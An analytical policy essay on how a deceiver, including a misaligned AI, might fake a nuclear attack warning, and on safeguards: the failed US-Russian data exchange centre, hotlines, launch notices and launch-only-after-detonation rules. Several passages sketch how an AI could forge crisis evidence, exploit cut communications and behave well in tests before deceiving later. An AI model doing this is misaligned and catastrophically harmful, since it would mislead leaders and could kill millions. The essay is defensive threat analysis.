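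The magazine compares them with Russia's October 2022 campaign of false stories about a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. People ran that campaign, using deepfakes among other tools. The researcher Polina Sinovets argues that it risked a war between Russia and NATO.

An AI could also forge evidence of a crisis. Officers would give the same sensor report much more weight in a crisis than in calm times, so if they believed the forgery, an accidental false alarm would be far more dangerous, even though the AI had not tampered with any sensor.

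### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on four unnamed sources, describes how a false intelligence report circulated across the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

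Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which military officials were used to trusting. One source called the report "entirely false" and told CNN that it "almost started a war".

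This was a mistake, not a deception, and it did not involve missile warning. The account depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Still, the incident shows a weakness that a deceiver could use. The finished report did not make clear that its central claim came from a chatbot, so readers may have thought analysts had established it from the underlying intelligence. Merged sensor data can similarly hide a disagreement between sensors.

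Officials caught the error by asking where the claim came from. A few months earlier, Dumbacher had recommended that intelligence agencies make this easier by tracking which information came from AI and telling policymakers in a standard way. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already attaches a notice to reports with machine-generated content. Such a notice would probably have helped with the ship, but a forger would leave it off, so officials also need to be able to trace a report back to the original evidence.

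### Causing a real launch or explosion

The remaining possibility is that leaders misread a real event. An AI might cause a missile launch, or wait for a routine one and surround it with false information. Dumbacher suggests that a leader who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

Satellites and radars would both confirm the launch, but their measurements would still help officers judge whether it was an attack. A test missile usually comes down in a test area or the open ocean, and once radars have tracked it, officers can predict its impact point well enough to see that no American target is in danger. The deception would work best in the first few minutes, when only the satellites have detected the missile and the predicted impact area is still large.

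One missile would also look nothing like a massive first strike, but it might look like the start of one, as the Norwegian rocket did in 1995. Advance notice of launches reduces this danger if the notice reaches the right people. So does a quick call to the other government, although Dumbacher points out that Washington has a crisis hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing.

To launch a nuclear missile at the United States or set off a nuclear explosion, an AI would have to overcome another country's guards, codes and crews, or fool its leaders. A non-nuclear explosion would be easier to cause, and enough false evidence might lead people to blame the wrong country. Missile-warning sensors could do little to show who was responsible, and investigators might need days to find out.

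### Would human judgement expose a fabrication?

Many experts doubt that an AI could start a nuclear war by any of these means. Geist and Lohn report that participants in RAND's 2017 workshops dismissed "the Hollywood nightmare of malevolent AIs" and worried about more ordinary problems, such as leaders trusting an AI adviser too much. The participants they call "complacents" thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" worried most that an adversary could trick whatever AI a country used.

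The study gives little argument for setting the malevolent AI aside. It reasons that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would have many ways to destroy humanity besides nuclear strikes, so nuclear safeguards would hardly matter. That may be right for an AI that doesn't need nuclear weapons. But the reasoning leaves out an AI that could fake a warning and couldn't get its way by other means. The safeguards could matter a great deal against such an AI.

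RAND returned to the subject in May 2025 with a report on whether AI could cause human extinction, with nuclear war as one of three scenarios. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI was unlikely to do so on its own at present, but could still do great damage if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A RAND scientist similarly argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people suppose.

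These findings are less reassuring about a faked attack than they may seem. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to causing human extinction. An AI also would not need the authority to make decisions if it could fool a president into making them.

A later RAND study, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, according to RAND's November 2025 summary. Its reasons were that leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions and human oversight add further protection. This is a fair description of how countries have avoided war so far. But deterrence works by making leaders afraid to attack first, and it offers less protection when they believe the other side has already attacked.

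AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems plausible, but a faked warning would mislead the leader's own judgement. The commentary notes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It adds that people under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, which they might reject after hours of discussion.

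The best argument for human judgement is that it worked in both 1960 and 1979, when the political situation gave officers reason to doubt the warning. A fabricated attack would also have to fit everything else leaders knew about the other country, including whether its leaders had gone to shelters and its submarines had left port, and an AI could not easily falsify all of that.

But a deceiver who waited for a crisis could also forge some of the evidence that made an attack seem plausible. Leaders would then have to notice what was missing, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. So human judgement seems likely to expose a crude fabrication in calm times, but is much less dependable against a well-prepared one in a crisis.

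People may also trust AI too readily. Dumbacher cites research that people with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output, even on national security. At the RAND workshops, willingness to let a computer influence nuclear decisions seemed to differ by generation, and Geist and Lohn expected those in charge by 2040 to be more comfortable with it. In 2026, some of CNN's sources likewise thought young analysts were more likely to trust AI uncritically.

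Dumbacher and RAND's Geist and Lohn disagree about using AI in the warning system itself. Dumbacher would keep it out of early warning and command, and limit it to tasks such as cybersecurity and switching on backup power. One reason is the lack of data from real attacks to train a model on. Geist and Lohn acknowledge this but point out that people also lack experience of real attacks. They think AI might eventually make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of a launch on a false alarm, though the workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would be just after it was introduced.

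Geist and Lohn may be right about accidental false alarms, but the case for Dumbacher's position is stronger when warnings are spoofed. A model inside the warning system gives a deceiver another target to corrupt, and the model might itself be the deceiver. Good test results would give only limited assurance, because a misaligned AI could behave well in tests and fake a warning later.

Dumbacher also suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to check the information behind a nuclear decision. She argues that the United States should put accuracy before speed because enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. Such checks take time, however. Officials found the error about the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air, and they could have delayed the boarding if they had needed longer. In an apparent ICBM attack, the president would have only about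 13 minutes after radar confirmation, and checking for longer than that would rule out launching under attack.

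## Shared early-warning data: the US-Russian centre that never opened

If American screens showed a Russian attack, the Russian government would know better than anyone whether it was real. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, where officers from both would exchange warning data around the clock. A deceiver would have to corrupt two separately built and operated warning systems to fool both countries. But if Russia were really attacking, it could falsify the data it shared.

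### From a summit to an abandoned building

The idea for the centre followed a false alarm in 1995, when Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the plan in Moscow on 2 September 1998. According to John Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (2001), the two governments had prepared little, and neither president was in a strong position, since Clinton faced impeachment and Yeltsin's health was failing. The talks stopped in spring 1999 because Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

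Widespread fear that computers would mishandle the change to the year 2000 revived them. The United States trusted Russia's warning computers less than its own. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre on Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near but not inside NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex. Steinbruner reports that both sides found the experience congenial and that the date change caused no major problems. Those 27 quiet days seem to be the only practical trial the idea has had.

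Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed the agreement for a permanent centre on 4 June 2000, and it was supposed to start work a year later. In December the two countries' foreign ministers added a second memorandum, on giving notice of missile launches. George W. Bush became president the following month, and his administration put the project under review. By June 2001 the building in Moscow stood empty on an overgrown lot.

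The official obstacle was money. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, according to a 2001 Fox News story (dated 2015 on its website). American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, thought the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these questions within two months.

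Seven years later Jamison was in Moscow, still negotiating them. The U.S. State Department cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) describes a day of talks about who would pay for any damage. Asked what damage they had in mind, the Americans suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the car park, or a design defect that made a terrorist attack on the building more harmful to its neighbours. The Russian negotiators provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other. They refused to give American contractors the same protection, because they thought contractors should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else on a building site. The head of their delegation said the foreign ministry could not justify corporate immunity to the Russian parliament. The question of taxes was also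 unresolved and had to go to the finance ministry.

This dispute could block the whole project because Article 15 of the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2000) barred construction until separate agreements on liability were in force. The presidents had signed the memorandum before their lawyers agreed on liability.

Still, the legal questions look too small to explain eight years of delay. The American draft borrowed its liability terms from a 2006 agreement on plutonium disposal, so the two governments had already settled similar questions for a more hazardous project. They probably could have settled these too if either had badly wanted the centre.

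The memorandum took effect on signature and had a ten-year term, which the two countries could agree to extend by five years at a time. There is no known public record of an extension, so it apparently lapsed on 4 June 2010 without the centre having exchanged any data. The Clinton Presidential Library's guide to its records on the subject describes the centre as staffed 24 hours a day, although it never opened.

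### What the officers would have seen

The memorandum provided for six two-officer crews from each country, so two Americans and two Russians would probably have been on duty at any moment. The permanent staff would have numbered 97, including 50 Russian security personnel.

When a country's warning system detected a launch, its officers would have passed on a short report with these entries:

- the time of launch, in hours and minutes
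- the place of launch, to a minute of latitude and longitude (about two kilometres)
- the general type of missile, such as ICBM
- the compass heading at launch, to the nearest degree
- the area and, if known, the time of impact
- whether it was a single or a multiple launch

The launch position is precise enough to identify a missile base, but the other entries are much rougher. Rounding a heading to the nearest degree moves the predicted impact of a 9,000-kilometre flight by up to 55 kilometres to either side, and a missile at full speed covers about 400 kilometres in a minute. Steinbruner judged that an impact point calculated from these figures would be too crude for operational use. The reports would also have lacked any estimate of their uncertainty, which would make it hard to tell whether an American and a Russian report described the same missile.

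The last entry is the oddest, because a launch of two missiles and a launch of a thousand would both appear as "multiple". The number of missiles is one of the best clues to whether a warning makes sense, as it was for Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

Each country would have sent processed results, not raw sensor data, without specifying which sensors they came from. This would have protected military secrets, but a Russian officer would not have known whether an American report was based on infrared satellites, radar or both. The memorandum called for reports in near real time "if possible" and set no deadline.

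The exchange would have grown in three phases. The first would have covered the two countries' own ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, and most of their space launches. The second would have added their other ballistic missiles above a certain range or height, and the third would have added threatening or confusing launches by other countries. The 1995 research rocket was neither a weapon nor an orbital launcher, so the first phase would not have required a report on it. The phases had no dates, and a joint commission had to approve each step.

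### A false attack on American screens

The next table sets out a plausible sequence of events if the centre had opened and American screens then showed hundreds of ICBMs rising from Russia when Russia had launched nothing. The timings are based on guesses that an American report would take about a minute to reach Moscow and that the Russians would need five minutes to check with their commanders.

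| Minute | In the United States | At the centre in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Screens show a mass launch | Nothing yet |
| 3 | First conference begins | American report arrives: ICBMs, "multiple" |
| 3–8 | Officers wait for radar | American officers question the Russians, who call their command centre |
| 8 | Washington hears the reply | Russian officers say there has been no launch |
| 10 | Radar should confirm the attack, if it is real | Russian screens still show nothing |
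| 23 | Last moment to order a launch | |

The reply would arrive slightly before the radar evidence, in time to be useful. But if the supposed missiles came from a submarine 15 minutes' flight from its target, the reply would arrive at minute 8, the last moment for a launch order.

Russia would have contributed more through conversation than through data. The report format had no entry for "nothing detected", so a blank Russian screen could have meant that there was no launch, that the Russian sensors were not watching that area, that the report was late, or that Russia was hiding an attack. The two countries intended the centre to resolve ambiguous situations but left the procedure for a later agreement. Russia also built its warning satellites mainly to watch other countries' launch areas, so they might have provided little information about launches from Russia itself.

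The American data shared through the centre might also have helped expose a false warning, though this was not its purpose. Steinbruner expected Russia to receive essentially the information the United States already sent to allies and regional commands. If that feed bypassed the computer that produced the false picture, the American officers in Moscow would have seen no attack in the American data either, and could have told Washington so. The feed would not have helped if the false data had entered at a sensor's ground site, before the feeds divided.

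Russian commanders would also have learned from the American report that the United States thought it was under attack. They would then have had a reason to deny it at once, with all the proof they could find. But they would also have known that American missiles might be launched within minutes, which in a crisis could have tempted them to fire first. American commanders who believed in the attack would have had little reason to keep telling Moscow what their sensors detected, and might have cut the feed when the two sides most needed to communicate.

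### What a denial is worth

A government has strong reason to deny launching a surprise attack whether or not it did, so a denial alone should hardly change anyone's mind.

In the earlier crisis example, the chance of a real attack was 90 per cent after warnings from two sensors with some shared faults. Suppose Russia would issue a denial 99 per cent of the time if it were innocent and 95 per cent of the time if it were attacking. A denial would then lower the chance of a real attack only from 90 to 89.6 per cent.

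Evidence that an attacker could rarely fake would be far more reassuring. Suppose Russia could produce it half the time if it were not attacking but only one time in 50 if it were. Seeing it would lower the chance of an attack from 90 per cent to 26. Such evidence might come from American-owned sensors beside Russian silos, or from satellites that the two countries operated together. A 2001 proposal, RAMOS, called for two such satellites, which would have viewed missile plumes from widely separated angles. Live video from a Russian missile base would have been fairly persuasive in 2000, but is less so now that software can generate it.

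The JDEC's reports would have fallen well short of this standard, because they would have been summaries that each government prepared itself, from sensors it did not name. Geoffrey Forden, the MIT researcher who studied the 1995 alarm, told the seminar at which Jamison spoke that the centre would not work because Russian officers would not rely on American information in times of tension. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own system. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, conceded that an exchange would probably have helped to explain the Norwegian rocket, but doubted its value in a serious crisis for the same reason.

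These objections are strong when the two governments suspect each other, but they need some adjustment if a third party has faked the warning. Russia would then want the Americans to learn the truth as badly as the Americans would, since mistaken retaliation would target Russian cities. It might open its command posts, move its leaders into plain view, or reveal sensor data it had kept secret for decades.

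However, Washington would not know that it was dealing with a third party, since a Russian attacker could also blame a hacker or an AI. The shared interest in exposing a deceiver therefore does little to make a denial credible during an alarm. It is a better reason for both countries to prepare evidence that an attacker could not produce, and to do so in calm times, because independent sensors at a missile base, for example, cannot be set up in ten minutes.

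The credibility problem is also smaller when neither country is the suspected attacker. If American screens showed missiles coming from North Korea, Russia would usually have less reason to lie about what its radars had detected. Steinbruner noted that Russian experts preferred to start with a full exchange of data about a third country of mutual concern, such as Iran. They thought the United States would be more willing to share good data about Iranian missiles than about the routes its own missiles might take.

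### False data in the shared channel

A second country's report is independent only if the deceiver cannot alter it on the way. The exchange would have added computers, communications lines and people to the warning process, and a deceiver could have used any of them to insert a false report. Suppose the United States received a false warning of a Chinese attack, and a corrupted line then delivered a matching report from Russia. American officers might find the warning more convincing than if they had only their own sensors, because two rival governments would appear to agree.

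Concealing the sources makes this harder to catch. An officer who knows which radar produced a report can ask whether that radar could have seen the missile. Without the source, the officer also cannot tell whether the report is based partly on American data. If Russia fed American reports into its own warning system and then reported the combined result, the United States might receive its own error back as Russian confirmation. The memorandum did not call for this, but officers would have had no easy way to detect it.

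Having people from both countries in one room is a useful safeguard, because a forger can imitate a voice on a telephone line much more easily than a colleague at the next desk. The American officers would still have had to report home over a line from Moscow, and the Russians would have depended on what their own command centre told them. But the officers would have known each other and could have asked each other awkward questions about a false report.

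A true denial could also fail if nobody believed it was genuine. Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, warn that advances in AI may cast doubt on the authenticity of sensitive communications. A deceiver might not need to forge a message from the Russian president if American officials already suspected that any message in his name was fake.

### Podvig's case against sharing

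Most writers on the JDEC expected it to help or, at worst, to have no effect. But *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) argued that real-time data exchange and better Russian warning systems were both more likely to cause an accidental launch than to prevent one.

Podvig first argued that Russia relied little on its early-warning system. Its officers had watched their satellites and radars decline for years and had learned not to trust them, so in peacetime they were strongly biased against launching on a reported attack. A sudden upgrade would raise their confidence at once, perhaps by more than it raised the system's accuracy, and before they had time to learn its faults. Podvig thought the danger in the United States was too much trust in the system. It made fewer serious errors, but its operators might not question a false warning that looked credible, so the overall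 risk of a mistaken launch could be higher than in Russia.

His second argument was that nobody can foresee every way in which new sensors and links will interact with an old warning system. A data exchange is supposed to help when one country detects an attack and the other does not report it, but Podvig pointed out that this mismatch could itself create misunderstanding. If a sensor installed at a missile silo showed that nothing had happened, people might suspect that someone had tampered with it. A telephone call would clear this up in normal times but might not in a crisis.

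He also suspected that leaders who believed they had a good tool for managing crises would be more willing to enter them. He proposed instead taking warning systems out of the launch decision and keeping missiles off alert most of the time, in a way the other side could not observe.

The arithmetic of denials supports his point about mismatches. In the example, an innocent Russia could produce convincing evidence half the time, and a failure to produce any would raise the chance of an attack from 90 per cent to about 95. If an innocent Russia could instead produce it 95 per cent of the time, receiving the evidence would lower the chance of an attack to 16 per cent, but not receiving it would raise the chance above 99 per cent. A more dependable channel therefore makes missing evidence more alarming, and a deceiver could exploit this by cutting the line. American officers may already treat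 some failures this way, if Bruce Blair was right that NORAD counted an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

An officer who remembered that the attack might be faked would be less alarmed by the line going dead, because that would probably happen in a faked attack too. Training could teach this, but it is not clear that officers would remember it with 15 minutes left.

Steinbruner had already seen some of these dangers, but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that sharing only limited data might breed suspicion, and called a centre that worked well until its limits failed it in a crisis "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen". He therefore wanted both countries to receive all the sensor data at the same moment and run the same software on them, which would leave less room for suspicion. This would address Podvig's worry about mismatches, since both sides would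 see the same results. But identical software can make the same error in both countries, and one false input could mislead them both at once. Sharing raw data and having each country analyse them separately would be safer against a deceiver, even though the results would sometimes disagree.

Another part of Podvig's argument has weakened since 2006, when one could still hope that Russia would adapt to having poor warning and stop relying on warning in its plans. Russia has since rebuilt much of its warning network and kept the option of launching on warning. If Russia has become more confident in its warning system without shared data, refusing to share data no longer preserves the healthy distrust that Podvig valued.

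His argument about the United States has held up better, and it applies directly to faked warnings. A skilled forger would most like to deceive American officers who trust their system. An exchange that regularly gave those officers reason to doubt their own screens could help, provided they did not come to trust the exchange in the same way. Neither side of this debate has much evidence, because the only joint centre that ever operated ran for less than four weeks and faced no crisis.

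### Notices and hotlines that still work

Although the JDEC failed, several simpler arrangements have lasted. Some are notices that a country sends before launching a missile, and others are communication lines for asking questions when something looks wrong.

| Arrangement | Participants | What it provides | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Russia | Written messages between leaders | In place in 2025 |
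| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | United States, Russia | A permanent channel for notices and other messages | Carried launch notices in late 2024 |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | United States, Russia | At least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and submarine missile launches | Russia confirmed in August 2026 that it still sends notices |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 countries, not China | Notice of missile and space launches, with no clear deadline | Operating in 2026 |
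| Launch notification agreement, 2010 | Russia, China | 24 hours' notice of longer-range launches towards each other | Extended in 2020 for ten years |
| Hotlines, 1998 and 2008 | United States, China | Calls between leaders and between defence ministries | China has refused some senior-level calls |

The 1988 agreement on launch notices is the most impressive of those that survive. It has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026, *How the American “Better” Became the Enemy of the Good*) that the two countries were not discussing a replacement. Yet later that month the Russian foreign ministry said that it still exchanged launch notices with Washington (RT, 2026, *Russian Foreign Ministry Calls US Appeal on Missile Launch Notices Untenable*). In November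 2024, Russia even used the risk reduction channel to give notice of an Oreshnik missile that it fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

Either government can give such notices without sharing a building or revealing sensor data, and neither wants its missile tests mistaken for an attack. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls the 1988 agreement a model of how technical measures can survive extreme political tension, but counts the JDEC among the failures.

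Launch notices help officers avoid misinterpreting real rocket launches. They are nearly useless against a fabricated attack, because a real surprise attack would also come without notice. At most, a working notice system makes unexplained launches rare, so officers do not waste attention on routine ones.

Hotlines are more relevant, but a denial made over a hotline has the same weaknesses as any other denial. They also work only if the other side answers, and Sokov and colleagues report that the Russian defence ministry refused American calls for several months after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sokov and colleagues also list American lines to Beijing, while Dumbacher says Washington has no crisis hotline there. They may partly be using different definitions, since Sokov and colleagues describe the Chinese lines as less efficient than the Russian ones, and China's record of refusing calls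 makes them hard to count on.

### Proposals for something wider

The most detailed recent proposal, by Sokov and colleagues, is for a communications network linking the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It could connect any two members, or all five at once. Members could ask about anything that worried them, without first agreeing on a list of permitted questions. The American and Russian risk reduction centres provide a precedent for this flexibility. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to explain its military precautions to Moscow.

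They would also extend launch notices to more kinds of weapon, because long-range cruise missiles now matter more in war and no existing arrangement covers them. They do not expect quick progress. They write that Russia and China have so far preferred to discuss the political causes of conflict before technical steps, and that it may take years of small, voluntary measures to build the habit of answering questions.

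On 6 July 2026 China fired what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific. Five weeks later 41 countries, including the United States and Japan, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Russia dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was not among the countries addressed. China gave the United States notice of an ICBM test in September 2024, so it may be willing to give notice voluntarily while resisting any obligation to do so.

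In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The pledge is still the best opportunity in years for a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, which would mostly extend Russia's existing agreements with the United States and China.

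None of this would revive the JDEC's central idea of comparing what sensors had detected after a launch. Steinbruner's plan for a wider version remains the most complete. He proposed first adding the two countries' existing partners in missile surveillance, including Canada, Britain and Denmark on the American side and Belarus on the Russian side, and eventually China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran.

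More members would make a single government's lie easier to expose, and a country that was neither accuser nor accused would be a more credible witness than either. But the additional countries would help against a faked attack only if they had their own sensors covering the launch area. Many would instead be passing on American or Russian data, which would not provide independent confirmation.

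## Launching only after a nuclear detonation is confirmed

Sharing warning data requires another government's cooperation, but a country could decide on its own not to retaliate until a nuclear weapon has exploded. A faked missile attack produces no explosion, so under this rule it should not trigger a launch. Phillips and Starr (2006) proposed the best-known version, "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation" (RLOAD), in *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*.

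### How the rule would work

Much of the present procedure would stay the same. After a warning, officers would confer and brief the president, who could order retaliation "subject to the attack being real", as Alan Phillips put it in the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning*. The launch crews would then carry out every step except turning their keys. Detonation sensors would report to the command centres and directly to the crews, so that the crews could still retaliate if the attack destroyed the centres. If a nuclear explosion came at the predicted time, the crews would launch every remaining missile, which Phillips thought would take a few seconds. If none came, they would return to peacetime readiness.

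The missiles would stay on alert, and retaliation for a real attack would come only a few minutes later than under launch on warning. Phillips and Starr contrast this with de-alerting, which means physically changing weapons so they take longer to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. They think de-alerting needs a formal agreement, matching steps by both sides and inspections. RLOAD needs only an executive decision and fairly small changes to standing orders and to the routing of detonation signals.

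One country could therefore adopt the rule alone. Phillips and Starr would rather have no verification, because an attacker who could not be sure that the other side would wait would have to allow that its missiles might hit empty silos.

They estimate that the risk of a war caused by a false warning would fall by about half if one country adopted the rule, and to zero if both did. The first figure assumes that each country contributes half the risk. If Russia accounted for three-quarters of it, American adoption would remove only a quarter. An AI could also choose to deceive the country that was still prepared to launch on warning.

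### How sensors detect a nuclear explosion

US GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear detonations. Nuño and Standley explain in War on the Rocks that a nuclear explosion produces a unique mix of light, an electromagnetic pulse and ionising radiation, which also reveals the explosion's location and power.

The flash from a nuclear explosion is distinctive because it peaks twice. The fireball shines brightly, then dims as a shock wave of hot, opaque air spreads around it, and brightens again when that air cools and becomes transparent. For a 100-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere, the second peak comes about a third of a second after the start. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so when several satellites detect the same flash, small differences in its arrival time show where the explosion happened.

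Nuño and Standley call the chance of a false alarm "extremely low" but not zero. In September 1979, an ageing American satellite recorded a double flash over remote ocean south of Africa, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test.

Ground stations provide evidence that does not depend on satellites. Seismometers record vibrations travelling through the Earth, and pressure sensors record infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. The nuclear test ban treaty provides for 170 seismic and 60 infrasound stations worldwide. Their data go to many governments, including the United States and Russia.

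| Evidence | When it arrives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, pulse and radiation at satellites | Almost at once | Depends on a few ground stations to receive it |
| Vibrations at a seismometer 1,000 km away | About 2 minutes | Weak or absent if the explosion is high up |
| Infrasound at a station 1,000 km away | Nearly an hour | Too slow for a quick decision |
| Reports from people nearby | Seconds to minutes | The explosion may cut their communications |
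| Radioactive debris | Hours to days | Someone has to collect and analyse it |

Satellite reports also pass through shared equipment. Hayes describes a fixed processing system that sends them to every user of strategic missile warning, so a false report from that system could reach all the command posts at once. Nuño and Standley add that only a few large, expensive ground stations can receive the satellites' data. They want the government to stop encrypting the data so that companies could build cheap receivers and anyone could learn of an explosion. This would also give officers many more places to check a suspicious report, provided the receivers could verify that the signal came from the satellites.

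The Air Force has not treated the system as essential. According to Nuño and Standley, detonation detection ranked 14th of 15 space priorities in 2012, and from 2009 the responsible command tried to drop the radiation sensors. Without them, a forger would have had one fewer physical effect to imitate. A country that adopted RLOAD would need to give these sensors much higher priority, because a missed explosion could delay retaliation for a real attack.

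Strategic Command's 2011 instruction SI 534-16 requires officers to assess every nuclear detonation (NUDET) separately, whatever they have concluded about earlier missiles or explosions. This helps guard against deception, because neither convincing missile tracks nor an earlier real explosion proves that a new report of an explosion is true.

### What a deceiver would have to fake

Under RLOAD, a faked warning must be believed past the predicted time of impact, rather than only until the president's order takes effect, as under launch on warning. The deceiver then also needs a real nuclear explosion or convincing evidence of one.

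An explosion is harder to fake than a missile track because many more people can check it. Few organisations can observe a warhead in space, but anyone within tens of kilometres of a large nuclear explosion would probably see, hear or feel it. If a faked warning showed warheads exploding on the missile fields in Montana, the launch crews there would know that nothing had happened. If it showed an explosion in Washington, officers elsewhere could telephone someone in the city. A mass attack would cause hundreds of explosions, so a forger would have to fake them in many places or explain why only one warhead had gone off.

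Suppose again that a real attack and a successful forgery of missile tracks are equally likely. If the forger could also fake a detonation only one time in 100 (an arbitrary figure), waiting for a confirmed detonation would raise the highest justifiable confidence in an attack from 50 to 99 per cent.

The direct signal to the launch crews reduces this protection. With the president's conditional order already in place, a false detonation report at the predicted time could trigger a launch within seconds, before anyone had phoned the supposed target. The direct signal would also bypass the separate assessment that SI 534-16 requires. The rule would be safer if crews had to wait for an assessed report based on more than one physical effect. Assessment might take a few minutes, and a real attack might destroy some silo missiles in that time, but submarines could still retaliate hours later.

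Someone faking an attack would benefit from cutting communications with the supposed target, because a real explosion would cut them too and the silence would look like confirmation. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes delayed retaliation as an answer to spoofed warnings. The policy's potential weak point, according to the paper, is that an adversary might send a convincing false signal through several systems, provoke a launch order and then disrupt communications.

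They expect the delay to help because other means of communication would still work after a false warning. Officers could try commercial telephones, amateur radio or an aircraft, as the Strategic Air Command did in 1961. To maintain the deception, the attacker would have to block communications with a whole region for as long as retaliation could be delayed.

### When the explosion is real

A confirmed detonation shows that a nuclear weapon has exploded, but not that an enemy has attacked. *Prove It* (McDonnell, 2018) gives the example of an American bomber that crashed in Greenland during the Cold War. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the start of a Soviet surprise attack on an American base. A terrorist's bomb or a missile from a third country could cause the same confusion.

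RLOAD partly deals with this because the explosion has to come when the supposed missiles are due to land. An accidental explosion when no missiles were being tracked would not meet that condition. But a deceiver who could cause a real explosion, or knew of one in advance, might time a fake missile attack to match it.

Officials would also have to work out who was responsible, because detonation sensors cannot identify the attacker. In a missile attack, they would rely on the satellites and radars that had tracked the missile, so a forged track could lead them to blame the wrong country for a real explosion. A genuine track of a submarine-launched missile begins in open ocean and may not show whose submarine fired it. A smuggled bomb leaves no track. Scientists can compare radioactive debris with what they know about countries' weapons, but this takes days, and a match would not show whether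 someone had stolen the material.

The rule does not require anyone to retaliate. After a single explosion, with no more missiles on the way, a president would lose little by waiting for better evidence. But if the screens showed hundreds more warheads in flight, a president might feel the same pressure to launch as under launch on warning, and the explosion would seem to prove that the attack was real.

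### Would enough missiles survive?

The main military objection to waiting is that an attack could destroy the 400 land-based missiles in their silos. Contributors to the magazine Arms Control Today debated this objection in 2024. In *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) argued that the United States should not launch its missiles until officials had determined that a nuclear attack had occurred and worked out the best response. He thought submarines and bombers suited this approach but silo missiles did not.

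Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that the option to launch under attack is valuable because it deters. An attacker has to consider that it may use "potentially thousands of warheads for no apparent military gain", because the silos may be empty when they arrive. But von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, pointed out that the United States also has about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea. He argued that if those do not deter an attacker, a policy of launching silo missiles on warning will not either.

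Costlow's "thousands" seems too high for Russia alone at present, since von Hippel counts about 1,500 warheads on Russia's deployed strategic missiles. That number could grow now that New START has expired.

Costlow also listed locks, safing pins and other protections against unauthorised launch. Von Hippel answered that he was worried about an authorised launch made by mistake, the kind a faked warning would also produce.

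In *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated four Russian attacks 10,000 times each to estimate how many silo missiles would survive. With one warhead aimed at each silo, an average of 205 missiles survived. When Russia used all its deployed ballistic missiles, with three or four warheads for each silo, 102 survived. The larger attack used about 1,000 more warheads but destroyed only 103 more missiles. They assumed that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion disturbed another incoming warhead, so real losses would probably be lower.

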